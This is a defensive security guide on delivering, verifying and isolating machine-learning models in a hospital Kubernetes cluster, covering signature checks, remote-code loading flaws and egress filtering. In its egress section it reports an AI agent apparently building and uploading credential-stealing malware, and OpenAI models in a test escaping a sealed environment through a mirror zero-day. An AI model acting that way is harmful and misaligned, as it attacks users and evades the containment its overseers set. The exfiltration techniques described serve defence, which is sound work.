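The times in the last row are for `s3://` only. In the first two paths, Kubernetes downloads the model as an image, so the admission controller can check the image's signature and pin its digest. In the other two, KServe's downloader fetches the model after admission.

`oci+native://` relies on Kubernetes mounting images as folders, a feature that has been stable since version 1.36. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* gives model weights as one use for it, because an organisation can then keep the weights out of the server's own image. The hospital's admission controller may check only the images that containers run from and miss those mounted as folders, so the administrator has to configure it to check both.

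Delivering a model as an image is much faster after the first start because the machine keeps its copy. The `s3://` path downloaded all 140 gigabytes at every start, which took about 41 minutes. The first start from an image took twice as long as a plain download because the machine saved the compressed image and then unpacked it. The test did not include KServe's optional cache for downloaded models, which would presumably narrow the difference for later starts.

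Acme's signature covers only the original folder. If the hospital packs triage into an image, the admission controller checks the signature on that image, so the hospital has to sign it. The security team should therefore verify Acme's signature before packing the model, then sign the image in the hospital's name.

### A check inside the downloader

Many organisations will keep fetching models from storage, so the same contributor has proposed adding a check to KServe's downloader. Before the model server starts, the downloader would compare the files with an expected digest, verify an OMS signature, or both. The policy would specify the signer, the model's name and, if the signature includes one, the version.

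The contributor measured how much overhead hashing would add. SHA-256 processes a file piece by piece, so the file can be hashed as it downloads, and the digest is ready soon after the last piece arrives. The alternative is to download the whole file and then read it again from disk to hash it.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain download | 190 s | 2,220 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190 s | 2,220 s |
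| Hashing after the download | 204 s (7% more) | 3,407 s (53% more) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor computes the digest faster than the data arrives. Hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes for the large model, which is 140 gigabytes. The machine had only 32 gigabytes of memory, so it had to read the whole model from disk again. At the disk's maximum speed of about 131 megabytes a second, that takes nearly 18 minutes. On a faster disk, the second read would take far less time.

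The test ran on one rented cloud server with a single-node cluster, and the files came from storage on the same server. The 140-gigabyte figures are medians of five runs. Most of the data was random filler, which is a fair substitute for weights because neither compresses well. The measurements cover hashing but not the signature check, which takes about the same time for a model of any size. Checking a keyless signature may also involve network requests, which the contributor has not measured.

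The contributor wrote the proposal and two of the four delivery paths, and so has an interest in them looking good. However, the published results include the slow first start of the contributor's own path, and the raw data and test scripts are public.

In July 2026, the `oci+native://` path was already part of KServe, `oci+fetch://` was awaiting review, and the KServe community was discussing the proposed check. No later decision on the check seems to be public. The proposal leaves out `oci+fetch://` for now, although admission can't verify that path either. It also doesn't yet handle Hugging Face addresses well when they refer to a branch that can change. The hospital should not plan on this check until a KServe release includes it.

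### The model-validation operator

Sigstore already offers a way to check models on Kubernetes without KServe. Its model-validation operator (a program that automates a task within a cluster) verifies a model's OMS signature before the pod's main program starts, as Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains.

The administrator first records where the model and its signature are, who should have signed the model and which login provider the signer used. An engineer then labels each pod that needs the check. When someone creates a pod with this label, the operator adds an init container, a helper that must finish before the pod's other containers can start. The helper runs the OMS tool on the model's folder. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

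The operator therefore checks the actual files, which an ordinary admission check of the pod's image can't do. But the files have to be on a storage volume before the helper runs, so the helper can't check weights that Acme's program downloads after the program starts.

A pod without the label is also not checked, and adding the label to an existing pod has no effect until someone recreates it. The hospital could use a Kyverno rule to refuse any pod that mounts the model storage without the label. According to its description, the DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) also combines the operator with Kyverno. Organisations sign and verify container images but "almost never" do so with AI models, according to the same description.

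The helper has to read the whole model from the volume each time a pod starts. On a disk like the one in the KServe test, this would add about 20 minutes for a 140-gigabyte model. It would hardly affect a small model like triage.

Sigstore's undated introduction describes the operator as an early alpha prototype. It supports only one set of verification settings per namespace, so an organisation using models from several publishers would need a separate namespace for each publisher. Red Hat now distributes version 1.3.1 in its catalogue, so the software has probably matured since then. When the introduction appeared, Sigstore was still planning to connect the operator to policy-controller so that a cluster could refuse a tampered model before admitting the pod.

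### When the check and the load are separate steps

Checking the right model is not enough if the files change before the program uses them. Sigstore's example pod mounts the model's volume without making it read-only. If another program with access to the volume changed the weights after the helper had finished, the server would load the changed version. The hospital should mount the volume read-only in the pod and prevent other programs from writing to it.

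Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had a series of flaws of this kind in 2026. Like Transformers, it should run Python code from a repository only if the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that a repository could get its code to run without that setting. At the time, people downloaded the library about seven million times a month.

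Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. The first downloaded the repository and checked it for custom code. The second read the downloaded files, worked out which code the model needed and ran it. Only the first stage had a check, so any code that it missed and the second stage found would run without permission.

This could happen in several ways. The two stages recognised custom code by different rules, and a file with one particular name passed the check but still ran. A user could also take a model from one repository and its code from another, and the check covered only the first. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* traces this and two related flaws to the mistake of putting the check inside the download function.

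The two related flaws affected models loaded from a local folder. Nothing needed downloading, so Diffusers skipped the first stage, which included the check. This matters to organisations with a mirror, which often load approved copies from disk. A hospital that relied on leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have had no protection when loading those copies. It would have had to look for Python files when it approved the model. The library's maintainers recommended the same precaution to people who could not update at once, according to The Hacker News.

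Another flaw involved timing. In the first stage, Diffusers made two requests to Hugging Face, one for the configuration and one for the remaining files. Unless the user had pinned a version, each request returned the newest commit. If the repository changed between the two requests, Diffusers checked the old configuration and then ran code from the new commit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, puts it at about 0.5 seconds.

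An attacker could hardly time a change to hit such a short gap for one chosen user, but a popular repository has many users. With 10,000 new downloads a day, a change made at a random moment would fall within somebody's 0.3-second gap about once in 29 attempts. Users who already had all the files in their local cache were safe. So were users who had pinned a full commit hash, because both requests then returned the same version. Pinning would not have helped against the other flaws, since the harmful file could be part of the pinned commit.

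Zafran, the security company where Zaban and Shani work, reported the first and last of these flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March, and version 0.38.0 of Diffusers fixed all of them on 30 April. The new version checks for permission at the point where it loads the code. This design is better because there is only one decision about what counts as custom code, and the check applies to the code that is about to run.

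Transformers had a similar weakness for users who had already set `trust_remote_code=True`. In some cases it read the configuration from one commit and then fetched the Python code from a newer one. It printed a warning that the code had changed and should be checked for anything malicious, but ran the code without waiting for an answer, so the code could have finished running before anyone read the message. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

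### Blocking, warnings and outages

When the hospital expects a model to be signed, it must block any copy without a signature. Some administrators may want to refuse only invalid signatures, since most publishers don't sign their models. But an attacker who can replace triage in the hospital's storage can also delete `model.sig`, and won't need to forge a signature if the hospital accepts unsigned copies.

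The same applies when the check can't finish. The KServe proposal would refuse to start a model if the signature were missing, if the verifier crashed or if it couldn't reach the keys it needed. Otherwise an attacker could get a bad model accepted by making the verifier fail.

Most of these tools also have a warning mode. VMware describes two modes for policy-controller. The default, "enforce", refuses images that fail the check, while "warn" only reports the problem. A harmful pickle file runs its commands while it loads, so a warning does not prevent the damage, though it may shorten the attack if someone is watching for it. The KServe proposal describes its warning mode as a temporary aid for moving existing systems to signatures, and says it should not be mistaken for a security control.

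Warning mode is useful before the hospital turns on blocking because it shows which images and models would fail, so staff can sign or replace them without interrupting anyone's work. Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* gives a sample Kyverno rule that starts in warning mode and switches to blocking after a trial period. The hospital should set the switch date in advance, because a rule that only warns causes no complaints and could easily stay that way for years.

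Kyverno has a separate setting for what Kubernetes does when Kyverno doesn't respond. In Kyverno's own examples, Kubernetes waits up to 30 seconds and then rejects the pod. If the hospital chose to accept the pod instead, an attacker who could crash or overload Kyverno could run unsigned images, even with every rule set to block.

Strict blocking can cause outages. Suppose Kyverno fails at 2 a.m. Triage keeps running, because admission applies only to new pods. At 3 a.m. the machine that runs triage breaks down, and Kubernetes tries to start a replacement elsewhere. It can't until Kyverno is working again, even though nothing is wrong with the image. Running several copies of Kyverno on different machines makes this less likely.

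The registry can cause the same problem, since Kyverno has to fetch signatures from it. The hospital should copy signatures into its mirror along with the images, so that a failure at Acme's registry doesn't stop the hospital's pods.

A cluster's own components, such as its internal address service, also run in pods. Sigstore warns that applying policy-controller to every namespace by default "might cause some grief in system namespaces". If the rules blocked the address service, the controller might be unable to find the registry, so it couldn't approve anything else. Administrators should therefore test these namespaces separately and turn on blocking there last.

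A genuine signature may also be in a format that the checker can't read. According to its documentation, policy-controller can read attestations but not plain signatures in the bundle format that Cosign 3 uses. If this is still true, an update to Cosign at Acme could make the hospital's cluster refuse a validly signed image. The hospital should test one image from each publisher's new signing setup before it enforces the rule.

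An attacker with access to the model storage could cause an outage by changing one byte of the triage model, because every new copy would then fail verification. The KServe proposal accepts this risk. That seems reasonable, since the same attacker could stop triage just as easily by deleting the model, and doctors will notice a missing model much sooner than an altered one.

During an outage, the quickest fix is to turn off the check for the whole cluster, so the hospital needs a narrower option ready beforehand. Kyverno lets administrators exempt images by name, but its example exempts everything under `ghcr.io/trusted/`, including images that don't exist yet. An emergency exemption for triage should cover one digest the hospital has already tested and should expire after a day. The KServe proposal lets only cluster administrators make such changes, so that a team in a hurry can't switch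 off its own checks.

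## What does egress filtering stop, and what gets through?

A harmful model can pass every check if its publisher planted a backdoor or if the scanners missed the harmful code. Egress filtering can still limit the damage when the model runs, by blocking malicious code that tries to fetch more code or send data out. It also forces developers to download models through the approved mirror by blocking direct access to Hugging Face.

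Many firewalls block only incoming connections. This doesn't prevent a reverse shell, because the victim's machine opens the connection and the attacker's commands arrive as replies. A stronger setting, default-deny, blocks every outgoing connection that isn't on a list. How well this works depends on how precise the list is.

### What a filter can read in encrypted traffic

Model hubs use TLS, the encryption behind addresses that start with "https". Suppose a server at the hospital requests `https://huggingface.co/acme/triage/resolve/main/config.json`. The table shows how much of this request each kind of filter can read.

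| Filter | What it can read | Narrowest rule that lets the request through |
|---|---|---|
| By IP address | The server's numeric address, the port and the amount of data | Everything at that address |
| By domain name | Also `huggingface.co` | All of Hugging Face |
| Inspecting proxy | Also the rest of the address, the type of request and the contents | Acme's repository |

Filtering by IP address works poorly for large sites, which often change their addresses and share them with other sites. Hugging Face (2024) said it serves downloads through CloudFront, an Amazon delivery network that has more than 400 locations and is also used by many other companies. In *CIDR range to download models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, Mark asked for a range of addresses that his company could allow. Hugging Face now publishes domain names for firewalls, but does not seem to publish an address range.

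A domain filter can read the domain name from the DNS lookup, which translates the name into an IP address, or from the start of the TLS connection, where programs normally send the name unencrypted. Malware can send an approved name in the TLS connection while connecting to a different address. Making all programs connect through a proxy is safer because the proxy receives the name and looks up the address itself. Kubernetes' built-in network rules work only with addresses and ports, so a cluster needs an extra tool or a proxy to filter by name.

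DNS lookups can also leak data. Malware can put a stolen password into a name such as `password123.attacker.example` and look it up. The lookup reaches the attacker's name server even if the firewall blocks every connection to that server. The hospital's servers should therefore be able to look up only approved names.

An inspecting proxy decrypts the traffic by presenting its own certificate for huggingface.co to the hospital's server. It reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to Hugging Face if the rules allow it. A rule can allow `/acme/triage/` and block other repositories, but the proxy must also allow the URLs the download library uses to look up commits. The weights come from separate storage servers, whose URLs may not show which repository a file belongs to.

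### Cloudera's list for its Model Hub

Cloudera sells software for storing and analysing data. Its Model Hub is a catalogue from which customers import models. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* lists the addresses that a customer's firewall has to allow. "Air-gapped" usually means that a network has no outside connection, but Cloudera uses it here for networks that reach the internet through a proxy. In May 2026 the list contained these entries:

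| Entries | What they admit |
|---|---|
| `huggingface.co` | Every public account and repository on the hub |
| Six names that begin with `cdn-lfs` | Hugging Face's older file storage |
| Three names under `xethub.hf.co` | Hugging Face's newer storage, called Xet |
| `*.cloudfront.net` | Every site that uses a CloudFront address |
| Four NVIDIA names | NVIDIA's model catalogue, and a server that collects usage data |
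| `github.com/cloudera/Model-Hub` | One repository if the filter can read full addresses, otherwise all of GitHub |

The first entry allows downloads from every publisher on Hugging Face. A domain filter would have treated the fake privacy filter of May 2026 the same as OpenAI's real one. It would probably have blocked the outside text-sharing site where the fake's script fetched a command. To distinguish between accounts, the hospital needs a mirror, an inspecting proxy or Hugging Face's own Content Access Policy.

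The CloudFront entry is much broader. Amazon gives its customers names made of random characters under cloudfront.net. Confluent, a company that makes data-streaming software, served downloads from d2p6pa21dvn84.cloudfront.net until February 2025. An attacker can also rent a CloudFront address and use it to deliver malware or collect stolen data. An administrator reading the firewall's log couldn't tell that address from Confluent's, because nothing in Confluent's address identifies the company.

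Cloudera's list for its ready-made machine learning projects, *AMPs in airgapped environment with Proxy*, has similar entries for Google's and Amazon's storage services. It also includes `*.github.io`, where anyone with a GitHub account can publish a website. Rented storage is especially risky because an attacker can set it up to accept uploads.

The notation can also make an entry broader than intended. Cloudera's list includes `* huggingface.co` and `cdn-lfs.huggingface.co*`, and products interpret the asterisk differently. If a filter treats the asterisk as "any characters" and ignores the space, the first entry also matches `my-huggingface.co`, which a stranger could register. The second could match `cdn-lfs.huggingface.co.attacker.example`. Three other lines contain fragments of a proxy's configuration, so an administrator can't paste the list into a firewall without editing it.

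### When the hub moves its storage

When someone downloads a model from Hugging Face, the main site supplies the list of files and checks permissions, then directs the download software to a storage server for the weights. Hugging Face has changed its storage servers several times, and each change can break an allow-list of exact hostnames.

The forum thread *Download via Xet* (2026) reconstructs the changes. In October 2024 Hugging Face's staff listed separate storage names for the United States and Europe. In February 2025 they explained that Hugging Face's move to Xet had added `cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co` to the download path. Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub* explains that Xet divides files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes so that it doesn't store or transfer identical chunks twice, and that a bridge serves older download software. The new download software came out in April 2025, and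 a post in *How to get a list of all Huggingface download redirections to whitelist?* told users to allow two more names for it.

Hugging Face added an official table of nine hostnames to its documentation in July 2026. Cloudera's May list had only five of them. It lacked two European Xet servers and two delivery servers in the United States. Six of the eleven Hugging Face entries in Cloudera's list, including the CloudFront wildcard, were not in the new table. A shorter list in Cloudera's *Model Hub in air-gapped installations* has no Xet hostnames.

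An outdated allow-list can be hard to diagnose because the configuration downloads normally from huggingface.co before the weights time out. The list can also miss a regional server. In *Lfs forcing to cdn-lfs-eu-1 endpoint*, a user in the United States was allowed to reach the American storage server, but Hugging Face sent the download to the European one, apparently because the model was tagged as stored in the EU. Turning off Xet doesn't reliably help, since the older download method can lead to the same delivery servers.

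A longer-lasting solution is to allow everything under huggingface.co and hf.co, at any depth. Only Hugging Face can create names under these domains, so the rule is far safer than one for all of CloudFront. The administrator has to check whether the firewall's wildcards cover more than one level, because in some products `*.hf.co` matches `cdn-lfs-us-1.hf.co` but not `cas-server.xethub.hf.co`. If the hospital's policy requires exact names, somebody has to compare the list with Hugging Face's table regularly. Either way, the hospital should test the rule with a real download, because opening a storage server's bare address can return an error even when downloads work.

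### Malware that sends data through the hub

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. The model's configuration pointed to Python files in the repository, which ran if a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. This code collected the container's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and the token that identifies a program to its Kubernetes cluster. It then used an access token hidden in the code to save the data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

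The malware therefore didn't need a server of its own. If the hospital had allowed huggingface.co by domain, the theft would have looked like any other encrypted connection to an approved site.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The malware first ran on the agent's machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account released a second model without any weights, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning about it. Hugging Face shut down the attacker's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had stolen data from a real victim.

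Other malware has taken data from real victims this way. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an npm package that downloaded a remote-control program from Hugging Face. The program could upload stolen files to private Hugging Face datasets. SafeDep's *Inside MicrosoftSystem64* (2026) reports that the attacker's access token still worked on 28 May, more than a month after Satou's report. The datasets contained 417 screenshots from two victims and a 500-megabyte archive with 1,097 credential files from one of them. OSV's *MAL-2026-7017* lists another npm package that sent data out through Hugging Face and the chat service Discord.

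Default-deny would still have disrupted the js-logger-pack attack, because the program received its commands from a fixed IP address unrelated to Hugging Face. In the version Satou examined, even the upload token arrived with the command to upload. But the program also checked Hugging Face for updates, so with huggingface.co open, the attacker could have released a version that uploaded files without a command.

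Default-deny works best against malware that contacts only unknown addresses. halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, traced a 10-kilobyte fake model to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. A list of approved domains would have blocked its connection to that server, but a list that allowed all of Amazon's IP addresses to keep Hugging Face's downloads working might have let it through. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, the trojan in the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 contacted its operators through Tor, a network that hides where traffic goes. Default-deny would normally also block Tor.

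The next table compares three settings. In each, the network blocks everything except the access to Hugging Face shown in the column heading.

| What the malware does | Hugging Face open by domain | Hugging Face open for reading only | No outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model connects to a server in Singapore | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| GGUF trojan connects through Tor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
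| js-logger-pack takes orders from a fixed IP address | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| js-logger-pack downloads its program from Hugging Face | Gets through | Gets through | Blocked |
| "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" uploads credentials to Hugging Face | Gets through | Blocked | Blocked |

Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks egress filters stop in real organisations. The closest evidence is how often malicious models use the network. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case confirmed, 14 (about a third) made outbound connections. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* (2024) reports that around 20% of the models flagged in an earlier scan opened a reverse shell, though security researchers may have made many of them. Some malware that uses the network may also not have done so during the tests. These figures suggest that egress filtering could help against a large minority of malicious models.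 It does not stop malware that deletes local files, or a backdoor that makes triage label an urgent message "not urgent".

A filter at the edge of the hospital's network also doesn't affect traffic between machines inside it. Malware that couldn't send out a stolen Kubernetes token might still use it inside the cluster, so the hospital needs internal rules that limit triage's connections to other hospital systems.

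### Separate machines for downloading and serving

The cheapest design uses one machine to download models and another to run them. The download machine can reach Hugging Face, but it holds no patient data and never loads a model. The serving machine handles patients' messages and has no outside access. If the hospital had downloaded "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", the malware would have run only on the serving machine, where its attempt to upload data would have failed.

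This setup requires a second machine, and hospital staff have to copy every update across. They also have to avoid installing packages on the download machine, because the js-logger-pack malware started during installation. Files should move only from the download machine to the serving machine. If both machines can write to the same storage, malware on the serving machine could leave patient data there for a second malicious program on the download machine to send out.

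An internal mirror does the same for the whole hospital if developers' machines and servers have no outside access. Triage doesn't need to contact any outside address, so the security team should investigate any blocked connection.

A mirror also saves bandwidth. Dragonfly (2026), a file-distribution software project, gives the example of 200 machines that each need a 130-gigabyte model. If every machine downloads its own copy, the hub has to send 26 terabytes. This would take nearly six hours on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, even at full speed, while a single copy for the mirror would take less than two minutes. The mirror still has to send a copy to each machine over the internal network.

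A mirror mainly requires storage, upkeep and staff time for approvals. An attacker could also get out through a mirror that fetches files on demand, because it has an outside connection. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that this happened in an OpenAI test, where such a mirror was the only network path out of a sealed environment. The hospital therefore has to patch the mirror quickly and apply default-deny to the mirror's outgoing connections too. A mirror that staff fill by hand needs no outside connection, but new models take longer to arrive.

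### Read-only access and its certificates

Developers who want to try many models may find a mirror too slow. The hospital could instead let them read from Hugging Face but not write to it. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking POST requests, which send data, to `/api/models/*/commit/`. This would have stopped the November uploads, but it wouldn't cover uploads to datasets, which use a different address. A broader rule would allow only GET and HEAD requests, which read data, on all Hugging Face domains. But some functions of the download library use POST to look up files, so the hospital would have to test the rule and perhaps add exceptions.

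Only a filter that can read inside the encrypted connection can enforce such a rule. In *[Network Access Inquiry] Confirming GET-only Requests to huggingface.co for Firewall Whitelisting*, a forum user whose firewall couldn't distinguish request types asked Hugging Face to confirm that downloads use only GET. That confirmation would cover only Hugging Face's software, so malware on the same machine could still send POST requests.

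Read-only access is safer on the hub's own domains than on shared content delivery networks. An attacker who rents a CloudFront address can record every request to it, so malware can send out stolen data in the URL of an ordinary GET request. The attacker normally can't see other people's requests to huggingface.co.

Another possible defence is Hugging Face's setting that requires visitors from an organisation's network to log in. The November malware used the attacker's own token, so this setting might have blocked the upload without the need for an inspecting proxy. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the setting in terms of page visits, so the hospital would have to test whether it also covers uploads by a program.

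The inspecting proxy's certificates take the most work. Programs reject the proxy's certificate for huggingface.co unless they trust the hospital's internal certificate authority, so administrators have to install that authority's certificate on every machine and in every container image. Even then, one part of a download may work while another fails, because Hugging Face's main library is written in Python and its Xet software in Rust, and the two may use different lists of trusted authorities or different proxy settings. The usual error is `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, which a developer could mistake for a missing name on the allow-list.

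Some developers will respond by turning off certificate checks, which would let anyone on the network path impersonate Hugging Face. The proxy also becomes a valuable target, because it can read access tokens and alter downloads. Checking a model against its signature or approved digest would still detect an altered file, provided the hospital got the expected signer's identity or digest through another channel.

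### Full isolation

A fully isolated network has no connection to the internet, even through a proxy or a mirror. Staff download models elsewhere, verify and scan them, and carry them in on a drive. None of the network routes in the table above would work, but malware could still copy data to the drive, and staff could then carry that data out. The hospital should use drives that the isolated machines can only read, or wipe each drive before it leaves.

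Every update takes manual work, including updates to the scanners and to the software that runs the models. Someone also has to bring in the list of digests of models reported as malicious. If those visits are a month apart, an approved model could stay in use for up to a month after it is added to the list.

The isolated machines can still verify signatures offline if staff bring in a current copy of Sigstore's trusted keys, or the publisher's certificate, along with the model.

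Full isolation makes sense if the hospital can run triage for weeks without an update and has staff to carry out the transfers. Otherwise, a serving machine that can reach only the mirror is easier to keep up to date. Developers can have read-only access to Hugging Face from other machines, as long as those machines hold no patient data or passwords for the hospital's systems.
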